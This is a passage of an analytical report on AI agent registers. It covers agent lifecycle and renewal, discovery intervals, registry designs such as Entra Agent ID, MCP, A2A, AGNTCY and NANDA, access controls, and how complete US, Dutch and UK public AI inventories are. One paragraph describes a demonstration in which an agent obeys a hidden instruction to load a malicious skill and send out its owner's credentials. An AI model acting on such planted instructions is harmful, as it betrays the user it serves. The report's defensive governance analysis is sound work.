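When a sponsor leaves, Microsoft transfers the sponsor's agents to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that no one is notified unless the company sets up notifications. The transfer keeps the owner field from being blank, but a manager who inherits 40 agents may know nothing about them, and confirming them all is quicker than learning about each one. A sponsor can also be a group, according to Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026).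 This avoids dependence on one person, though each member may assume that another is checking.

Stale entries are less dangerous if retiring an agent also revokes its access. This fails if the agent has credentials that the retirement process doesn't cover, such as a key from an outside supplier. Disabling an identity may not stop the agent either. Basha writes that disabling a blueprint, the template for a class of agents, instantly shuts down every agent made from it. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* more cautiously describes blocking agents from getting new access tokens, and warns that some Microsoft products may fall back to ordinary application accounts, which lack agent-specific tracking. Retirement can also break whatever depends on the agent. *AgentHub* gives the example of left-pad, a trivial software package whose removal disrupted thousands of projects.

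### One agent from creation to retirement

Suppose Jane Smith builds an agent that issues refunds for an online shop. On 2 March she asks for credentials to the order system. The credential service finds no entry for the agent in the register and refuses. Jane fills in a short form that lists the agent's purpose, owner, tools and permissions and explains how to stop it. Her manager approves the entry, and the service issues credentials that let the agent read orders and refund up to $50 at a time. While it runs, the agent renews its entry every day.

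On 20 March a colleague gives the agent permission to send email. In that night's comparison, the software finds that the permission isn't in the entry, so it suspends the permission and asks Jane. She approves it, and the software restores the permission and updates the entry.

In April the colleague copies the agent to another laptop. The credential check doesn't stop the copy, because the colleague copied the key too. Discovery software detects an agent on a second machine and creates a provisional entry for it. The colleague then registers the copy, and the service gives it a key of its own.

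Jane leaves in September. The personnel system notifies the register, and her manager has 14 days to confirm the refund agent or retire it. The manager keeps it until January, when the shop replaces its order system. The retirement process stops the agent and the scheduled task that could restart it, then revokes its keys and its permission to send email. It marks the entry as retired but doesn't delete it. When somebody tries the old key in February, the attempt fails, and the security team can look up which agent the key belonged to.

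Most of this works only because the agent has its own credentials. If Jane had let it log in with her password, nobody would have had to approve it in March, and it might have stayed unlisted until discovery software found it. When she left, closing her account would have cut off the agent's access without warning, and her manager might have learned that it existed from customers waiting for refunds.

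### Renewal every 24 hours

Suppose an entry expires 24 hours after its last renewal, and agents renew just before the deadline. The stale entry lasts almost 24 hours if an agent stops right after renewing, but only a few minutes if it stops just before its next renewal. If agents stop at random times, a stale entry lasts 12 hours on average, so a company where 50 agents stop every day has about 25 stale entries at any time.

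Rules for inactive accounts are much slower. A US government security rule for accounts in general, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must automatically disable accounts after a 35-day period* (2025), requires inactive accounts to be disabled after 35 days. Microsoft's preview policy for agent identities warns owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to EntraDiff. The year between disabling and deletion leaves time for an investigation.

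| Rule | Longest delay after an agent stops | Leftover entries or active accounts, if 50 agents stop a day |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal every 24 hours | 1 day | About 25 |
| Disable after 35 days of inactivity | 35 days | 1,750 |
| Disable after 90 days of inactivity | 90 days | 4,500 |

Access can last slightly longer than the entry, because a token issued just before the entry expires still works. If tokens last an hour, access can last up to 25 hours.

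These figures assume that the running agent renews its own entry. If a separate scheduled script does it, a stale entry can last as long as the script does. Daily renewal by human owners wouldn't work, because somebody with 20 agents would soon write a script to do it. It makes more sense for the agent to renew every day, which shows that it is running, and for the owner to confirm every few months that somebody still needs it.

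If a live agent misses a renewal because of a network fault, cutting off its access immediately would interrupt its work, such as issuing refunds. Deleting its entry without cutting off access would leave it running unlisted. The best compromise is probably to mark the entry as lapsed, alert the owner, and cut off access after a grace period. Agents that can do serious damage should have a short grace period or none. If an agent really has stopped, a two-hour grace period would also keep its access open for two more hours.

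If each of 1,500 running agents has only one chance a day to renew its entry and 1% of attempts fail, 15 live agents lapse every day. If agents try every eight hours instead, an entry lapses only after three failures in a row. If failures were independent, this would happen to one of the 1,500 agents about every seven months. But failures are often not independent. If the register itself is offline for more than a day, every entry lapses, so the software should suspend expiry during an outage.

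Renewing more often also makes stale entries last longer on average. An agent that renews every eight hours has between 16 and 24 hours left on its entry whenever it stops. Its stale entry lasts 20 hours on average instead of 12, so the company has about 42 stale entries at a time instead of 25. That seems a small drawback given that there are far fewer interruptions.

Microsoft has already required a one-off renewal. On 1 May 2026, its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) announced that agents registered through an old interface would stop working unless someone re-registered them by 15 June. This should have removed many abandoned agents, since nobody had a reason to re-register them. It could also have stopped useful agents whose administrators missed the notice. The number of agents that stopped, and the share that someone asked to restore, would show how well compulsory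 renewal separates abandoned agents from useful ones.

### How often to look for unlisted agents

Renewal has no effect on agents that nobody registered, so discovery has to be repeated too. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-01 set a precedent for the interval in 2022. It requires US civilian federal agencies to run automated asset discovery every seven days and to start a check of the discovered assets for known weaknesses every 14 days. This is much stricter than the six months in the CIS scoring rule.

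Scanning every seven days is reasonable for machines that last for years, but too infrequent for many agents. A weekly scan has a 2 in 7 chance (about 29%) of running while a two-day agent is active. To raise the chance to 90%, the company would have to scan about every 53 hours, assuming each scan detects every agent running at the time.

A log search can find an agent even after it has stopped, because its traces remain. A weekly search of a model gateway's logs can find a two-day agent several days late. By then, the agent may no longer be running, but there may still be a key to revoke. A company could therefore search its logs weekly for short-lived agents with little access, and use continuous alerts for any agent that handles payments or customer records.

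There is little evidence of how much the directive has improved federal inventories. Most agencies in GAO's 2025 survey still had problems with their hardware inventories, which frequent scanning evidently did not solve. But the survey didn't compare coverage before and after the directive, so agencies may have found many more of their devices even though their records still had problems. For agents, the directive is a useful precedent for setting a deadline, but it doesn't prove that a deadline works.

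### Directories for finding agents and registers for oversight

Most public designs for agent registries help developers and agents find other agents or tools. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs and praises decentralised ones. Some of the researchers are also building two of the five, AGNTCY and NANDA, so their praise is not impartial.

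| Design | Main purpose | Who supplies the entry | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Oversight within an organisation | Microsoft's platforms, developers or administrators | Generally available; its registry moved to Agent 365 in 2026 |
| MCP Registry | Finding public MCP servers | The server's publisher | Preview |
| A2A Agent Cards | Finding agents and giving them tasks | The agent's operator | Version 1.0 released in March 2026 |
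| AGNTCY directory | Finding agents by skill across many directories | The agent's publisher | Could include MCP and A2A records by 2025 |
| NANDA Index | Finding agents and verifying claims about them | The agent's operator or another registry | Deployment under way in 2025 |

The MCP Registry lists servers that agents use, not the agents themselves. It excludes servers on private networks, and Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* advises companies to host their own registries for those. The public registry launched with no guarantee that its data would last (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. A copy of the code on GitCode includes a February 2026 change that lets publishers mark a server as deprecated or deleted. This helps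 with maintained servers, but the publisher of an abandoned server is unlikely to mark it.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for communication between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each agent's operator publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on the operator's website. The card is a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. No complete list of these cards exists. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* still listed consolidating the work on registries among its future plans.

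Version 1.0 of A2A added signed agent cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). A signature lets other agents verify who issued a card and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the agent is still running, or that the operator has published a card for every agent it runs.

AGNTCY and NANDA do more to keep information current and verifiable. AGNTCY identifies each record by a code calculated from its contents, so changing the record changes the code. NANDA's index holds records of at most 120 bytes, each with a link to a fuller description elsewhere that the operator can update without changing the index. The credentials used to verify that description often last less than five minutes, and Singh and colleagues give a revocation time of under a second. These figures describe the design and are not measurements from a large deployment.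 Fast revocation helps only after somebody decides to revoke a credential.

AGNTCY, A2A and NANDA list or describe agents so that others can find them, but none is meant to enforce an organisation's rules. Prakash and colleagues note that AGNTCY leaves policy enforcement out of scope and that A2A users have to add governance themselves. They consider NANDA better at finding and verifying agents than at enforcing policy. An organisation could use any of the three to help find agents, but not as a complete list.

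Entra Agent ID comes closest to a register for oversight, though the list itself is now in Agent 365. Microsoft announced in *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* that the registry pages in Entra would disappear after 1 May 2026 and that Agent 365 would become the "single source of truth". Entra still supplies the identities. Microsoft says Agent 365 has also been able to import agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds since May, through a preview feature. Some agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools have no agent identity, and in September 2026 Microsoft began automatically migrating those in Copilot Studio.

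Google Cloud also ended support for MCP servers in one registry on 30 July this year and offered its newer Agent Registry as an alternative. Companies that rely on a supplier's register should expect such changes and compare the entries before and after. The US National Archives failed to make that comparison promptly after its own transfer.

### Controls that need no list of agents

All these mechanisms leave some delay, and an agent can do damage within seconds, so safety should arguably depend on controls that work whether or not an agent is listed. According to Columbus, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, told CrowdStrike's conference that enforcement belongs "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning".

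Denying access by default is the most general of these controls. A database with this control rejects every request that nobody has explicitly allowed. This still requires a list of permissions, but leaving an agent off that list is much less dangerous than leaving it off a monitoring list, because the agent is locked out rather than running unwatched. The control fails if the agent uses the login of somebody who has access.

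Network separation, which Equifax lacked between its databases, limits which systems an agent, or an intruder using it, can reach. Microsoft's network controls can restrict agents on employees' computers to approved web destinations, though they wouldn't cover an agent on a personal laptop. Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do once it has access. Moses's rule is that an agent should never be able to do more than the person operating it, but an agent operated by a finance director could still do a great deal under that rule.

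Spending limits work best when set on a shared account. A limit of $100 a day per agent would let 220 unlisted agents spend $22,000 a day, while a $5,000 limit on their shared account caps their total spending however many there are. One runaway agent could use up the limit and stop the others, but that is usually better than an unlimited bill. A spending limit does not prevent harm that costs the agent no money, such as the false police tip in Philadelphia.

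These controls seem to be recommended more often than they are used. Columbus cites a July 2026 survey in which only 18% of 116 enterprises isolated their highest-risk agents. An enterprise has to know which agents are riskiest before it can isolate them, so in practice even isolation can depend on a register.

The best reply to the objection is that a register helps after something goes wrong. In a CrowdStrike demonstration, an agent followed a hidden instruction to load a malicious skill and send out its owner's credentials. The software blocked the theft, and a search then found 12 agents that had used the same skill. The software could block the theft without a register, but the search needed a record of which agents existed and what they had loaded. Recalling a faulty model version or telling customers which agents handled their data also requires a register.

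A company needs less information to shut down agents if it is willing to stop all of them. Microsoft's customers can block all agent identities from logging in, including ones created later. But this would also stop useful agents, perhaps including those that schedule hospital appointments. It would miss agents that use ordinary application accounts, unless the company blocked those too. A selective shutdown causes less disruption, but somebody has to know which agent to stop and where it runs.

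The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Andrew Obadiaru, security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that companies should identify their agents and map their permissions before buying tools to control them. That order makes sense for rules tailored to individual agents. But a company can limit spending on a shared account or close a database to unknown users before it has counted its agents, and those steps protect it while it builds the register.

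Prakash and colleagues compared a register alone with a fuller system that also enforces policy and revokes credentials at retirement. In their simulations, the fuller system had 56–63% fewer incidents than no governance at all, and about 80% of its benefits disappeared if adoption stalled. The simulations use assumed probabilities, so they can't establish how much a register contributes.

### Could strict registration drive agents out of sight?

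If registering an agent takes a week and getting a personal subscription takes five minutes, some employees will choose the subscription. This concern is plausible because shadow IT often starts this way. The hidden agents would be on personal devices and accounts, where discovery works worst.

Whether a strict rule still helps depends on how many agents users hide to avoid it. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 10% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. Registration with a careful review cuts that chance to 5%, but hiding an agent raises it to 20% because nobody monitors the agent.

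| Share of agents hidden | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|
| No strict rule | 100 |
| Strict rule, 0% hidden | 50 |
| Strict rule, 10% hidden | 65 |
| Strict rule, 33% hidden | 100 |
| Strict rule, 40% hidden | 110 |

With these invented figures, the rule does more harm than good once more than a third of the agents are hidden. The real threshold would depend on how much the review helps and how much more dangerous hidden agents are, and neither is known.

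Some restrictions can't be applied to agents alone. For example, any Microsoft setting that stops employees from approving an outside supplier's agents also affects their ability to approve ordinary apps. An employee who can't connect a harmless calendar app may become less willing to ask the IT department about an agent.

Much of the problem goes away if registering is the quickest way to get a working agent. A company can approve a blueprint once, then let employees create low-risk agents from it in minutes, with each agent added to the register automatically. It can save the detailed questions for agents that need access to customer records or the power to make payments. It can also promise not to punish people who declare an agent they already run, though that promise would be hard to reconcile with blocking every unlisted agent as soon as it is found.

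Denying access by default helps here too, because a hidden agent can't reach company systems unless its user gives it a login or copies the data by hand. A company that introduces a strict rule should therefore watch for employee accounts that suddenly become active all night and for large downloads to personal devices. Finding fewer unlisted agents on company laptops would not be enough to show that the rule had worked, since employees might have moved the agents to computers that the company can't scan.

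## Do rules that require registers produce complete ones?

The United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have all told public bodies to list the AI systems they use. These requirements should be harder to ignore than a company's own registration rules, which the company can relax when they become inconvenient. Most of these systems are not agents, but the lists are the closest available test of how complete a compulsory register of agents would be. Auditors who searched for missing systems found some, but they seldom searched in a way that would let them calculate what share of systems the lists included.

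The US requirement is the oldest of the three. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI "use cases" every year. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* describes a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 571 use cases at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* puts the government-wide total for 2025 at about 3,600, up 70% in a year. This growth could mean more AI, more diligent listing or both, and an agency's list can grow yet become less complete if its use of AI grows faster.

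### Checking the entries

The easiest audit is to read the list and look for gaps in the entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared agencies' inventories with the government's instructions for filling them in. Of 23 agencies, 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned use cases, but only five gave complete information for every entry. The other 15 had errors or omissions, such as failing to state whether a system was already in use, and two had listed things that they later decided were not AI.

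The remaining three agencies reported no AI at all. This method can hardly detect errors in their inventories, because it relies on finding blank fields and an empty list has none.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory and found that one was not AI. The department did not verify that its entries were correctly labelled.

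The IRS, the US tax agency, has had more scrutiny than most agencies. Its inspector general, TIGTA, collected several lists of its AI projects for *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2025), and GAO later reviewed another list.

| List | AI projects or use cases at the IRS |
|---|---|
| Treasury inventory for fiscal year 2022, as GAO reported it | 22 |
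| Treasury response, August 2022 | 10 |
| Treasury report, June 2023 | 9 |
| IRS research office, July 2023 | 33 |
| IRS list, December 2023 | 68 |
| IRS inventory, June 2025 | 126 |

The IRS is very unlikely to have gone from nine AI projects to 33 in a month. Some of the later growth was real, because the IRS started more AI projects in 2023 than in any earlier year. But the December 2023 list also included a project that predicts how many criminal investigators will leave, and that project had been running since January 2008.

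TIGTA tested the July 2023 list. The research office kept a spreadsheet of 356 data projects, and project owners had ticked a box for AI on 33 of them. The evaluators decided that seven of these were not AI and added two that should have been ticked, leaving 28. After contacting the owners of those 28, they learned that another seven did not use AI. Elsewhere, the same evaluation reports 16 false entries. By either count, more than a third of the 33 entries did not belong on the list.

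The evaluators could spot the two unticked projects only because both were in the spreadsheet. They could not identify all of the IRS's AI projects independently, so their work doesn't give a coverage figure.

### Looking for what is missing

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or testing, or had stopped using, and they reported 433. Only 22 of these, or 5%, were in the government's public Algorithm Register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024).

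The 5% is easy to misread because it is a share of all 433 AI systems, whatever their risk. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), notes that not every AI system has to be in the register and that the deadlines for the ones that do were still more than a year away. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended, 120 were in use and five had an unknown status. If all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register covered 18% of those. Some members of the Dutch senate later misquoted the 5% as the share of *high-risk* systems in the register, in questions reproduced in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025).

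The court did not check whether the organisations' answers were correct or complete. It also excluded military and national security systems, as well as AI that civil servants used on their own initiative, which probably includes most of the shadow AI. Organisations had probably not registered the systems they forgot to report to the court, so the true coverage may have been below 5%.

The Dutch tax authority's figures are more useful, because they count only algorithms that national policy says should be registered. A Finance Ministry letter, copied at berthub.eu, lists 84 "impactful" algorithms at the tax authority and none in the high-risk category. The register contained 35 of the authority's algorithms, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house. If all 35 were among the 84, coverage was about 42%. The authority had planned to finish by the end of 2025,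 so it was not late. The figure of 84 is the authority's own count, and nobody outside seems to have checked it.

The Dutch register grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, the state secretary responsible told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In June, however, it contained nothing from the climate ministry's organisations, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025). The state secretary decided against a legal duty to register for the time being, but asked the government's own auditors to test whether the register was complete. This is the right test because the ministry's existing checks covered only the entries that organisations submitted.

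In the United States, a GAO audit found AI systems missing from the IRS's inventory. GAO reported in March 2026 that the June 2025 inventory had omitted tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. GAO had found earlier that the inventory also omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometrics. The IRS began adding two entries for ID.me, and the criminal investigators planned to submit seven more use cases. If all nine were active in June 2025 and missing from the inventory, its 126 entries covered at most 93% of the agency's AI uses. The share could be much lower, because the IRS had not searched thousands of contract documents for other uses of AI.

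From 2021 to 2023, the Small Business Administration missed the only publicly reportable AI system that GAO could identify at the agency, a machine-learning system adopted in 2021 to detect fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Officials believed they had nothing to report in those years. They had asked about AI only within the chief information officer's department, and the system was elsewhere in the agency.

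In 2024 the same agency compiled an internal list of 21 use cases but did not publish it. Nobody could tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left and had not documented their decisions. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026. All seven entries had operational dates in 2025, although officials said the projects were still in early development and had no end users.

### Lawful and wrongful omissions

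A public register can legally omit some systems. The US Department of Defense is exempt from the inventory requirement altogether. The IRS could lawfully leave 65 of the 126 use cases in its internal inventory out of the public one, so the public version could list fewer than half of them.

Because agencies may lawfully withhold some systems, a public register's coverage should be measured against both all systems and those that must be published. Suppose an agency runs 200 AI systems and may withhold 80 of them. If it publishes 90 of the remaining 120, the register covers 45% of all its systems but 75% of those it had to publish. An auditor should ask why the other 30 are missing. The auditor should also check that the 80 appear in the agency's internal register, because a system that is too sensitive to publish still needs patches and access reviews.

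The IRS's criminal investigators told GAO that they might have left some tools out of the inventory because listing them would have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. But IRS policy required the internal inventory to include all unclassified AI. GAO suggested giving sensitive systems a brief, general entry there and keeping a separate, more detailed list of them. Companies could do the same for agents that work on fraud investigations or legal disputes.

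The UK's rules make it particularly hard to tell lawful omissions from wrongful ones. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments must publish a record of certain algorithmic tools. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* extends the duty to other public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) that the duty covers tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact directly with the public. An agent that sorts a department's internal invoices would probably need no record. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information for reasons such as law enforcement and commercial confidentiality.

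Early compliance was low. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reported that only eight of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied with the standard. Computer Weekly reported that only seven records existed at the time. The survey asked organisations to judge their own compliance, and the standard had only just become compulsory for departments.

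By the end of 2025 the government had met its target of publishing every in-scope tool it had identified in departments, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. It had published 125 records, up from seven. However, the target covered only tools identified as of March 2025, so a department could meet it while having overlooked a tool. The target also excluded departments' associated public bodies.

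Even the number of records has caused confusion. A minister told parliament in July 2025 that there were over 70, and another said in November that there were "over 36", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The second figure was probably out of date. Tools missing from a public register are bound to be harder to count than the records in it, which anybody can count.

### Why systems are left out

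The IRS's 2025 policy required staff to report all AI but did not explicitly mention AI supplied by contractors. The officials responsible for the missing systems told GAO that they knew about the governance process but not that it covered their contracts. In the case of ID.me, they also did not know that the contractor was using AI.

This could affect many more systems, since about 80% of the IRS's listed use cases involved some contracting. Procurement staff objected that a keyword search might miss AI, because contracts usually describe the result the agency wants, not the technology. An official who had tried such a search thought it was feasible. The IRS already had contract-management software with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts, and had listed it in its AI inventory. Companies face the same difficulty when a supplier adds an agent to a product they already use.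 Asking suppliers to disclose agents in new contracts would help, but would miss those under old contracts.

Self-reporting also causes errors. The IRS research office's 2023 list depended on what project owners entered in a spreadsheet, and TIGTA found that the owners did not seem to update it regularly. Owners know their projects best, but they may not know the official definition of AI. In TIGTA's test, they sometimes ticked the AI box for non-AI projects and left it blank for AI projects.

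The Algemene Rekenkamer warned that organisations have an incentive not to classify a system as high risk, because they then avoid the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. The organisations classified only 30 of their 433 systems as high risk. Many of the others were probably harmless, such as software that transcribes interviews, so the low number doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But if the duty to register depends on the owner's own risk rating, an owner who rates a system too low avoids both the safeguards and the register entry that might have led someone to question the rating.

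Staff shortages weaken the checks that could catch these errors. The IRS's AI governance team lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. It also began accepting entries with only a name, contacts and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the 126 entries, such as a missing statement of benefits or no indication of whether the system was active.

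The team's decision to accept partial entries was reasonable for a short-staffed office, since a partial entry at least gives the security team somebody to call. But a register that accepts partial entries needs a deadline for completing them and someone to enforce it. Otherwise many entries will continue to lack the information reviewers need most.

The effect of penalties is harder to judge. The Small Business Administration published its first list more than three years after the US inventory law, and GAO responded by recommending that the agency write procedures and assign responsibility. A fine might have produced a list sooner, but it would not have made officials aware of another office's fraud-detection system, and it could have made them more reluctant to admit an old omission. Penalties probably work best against people who know about a system and choose not to list it. For systems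 that officials don't know about, searching contracts or accounts is likely to find more than penalties would.

### Does the duty apply to each running agent?

None of these government registers requires an entry for each running agent. The US register lists use cases, and the IRS and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) disagree about what counts as a separate one. The IRS had a model for choosing tax returns to audit for research, and two other business units began using it to find likely tax evasion. The IRS kept one entry for all three uses because they had a similar goal. GAO argued for separate entries because the risks and benefits could differ between groups of taxpayers.

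GAO and the IRS also disagreed about an entry that combined a program for translating computer code with a chatbot for answering questions about it. The two tools operated independently, but the IRS considered them part of one scenario. Under the IRS's approach, a single "developer productivity" entry could cover any number of coding agents. GAO's approach would list each tool separately, but not each copy of a tool. A use case can also cover a lot of activity. The IRS's 13 public chatbots and voice bots had nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 tax filing season.

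The EU's AI Act focuses on high-risk AI systems and places duties on the providers that develop them and the deployers that use them. The Dutch government told the Eerste Kamer that it expected public bodies to have to register their high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU published a regulation amending the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it is now in force.

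The amendments postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*. Mandatory registration will presumably be delayed too, since it depends on which systems count as high risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the amendments also change providers' registration duty.

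The EU register will be a poor guide to how many agents are running. A provider that sells a recruitment agent to 1,000 employers registers the system, not each copy. An agent that issues refunds for an online shop would probably not count as high risk, although it could lose a lot of money.

Security guidance comes closer to covering individual agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry that would list agents and their keys. The recommendation is not legally binding, and the registry's effect would depend on how operators issue keys.

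| Rule or guidance | What goes on the list | Would 1,000 copies of one agent need separate entries? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | AI use cases | No |
| UK transparency standard | Algorithmic tools that affect or deal with the public | Probably not |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Algorithms, with priority for high-risk and impactful ones | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | No |
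| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Agents and their keys | Yes, if each copy has its own identity and key |

Listing use cases rather than individual agents makes sense for public accountability. A citizen wants to know that the tax office uses AI to choose whom to audit, and would learn little from a list of every agent. But an incident responder has to find the individual agent. An organisation could meet both needs by giving each public entry an identifier and recording it for every agent in that use case. Auditors could then check whether each agent in a sample of those running has a public entry, which would reveal omissions they couldn't find by reading the public list alone.
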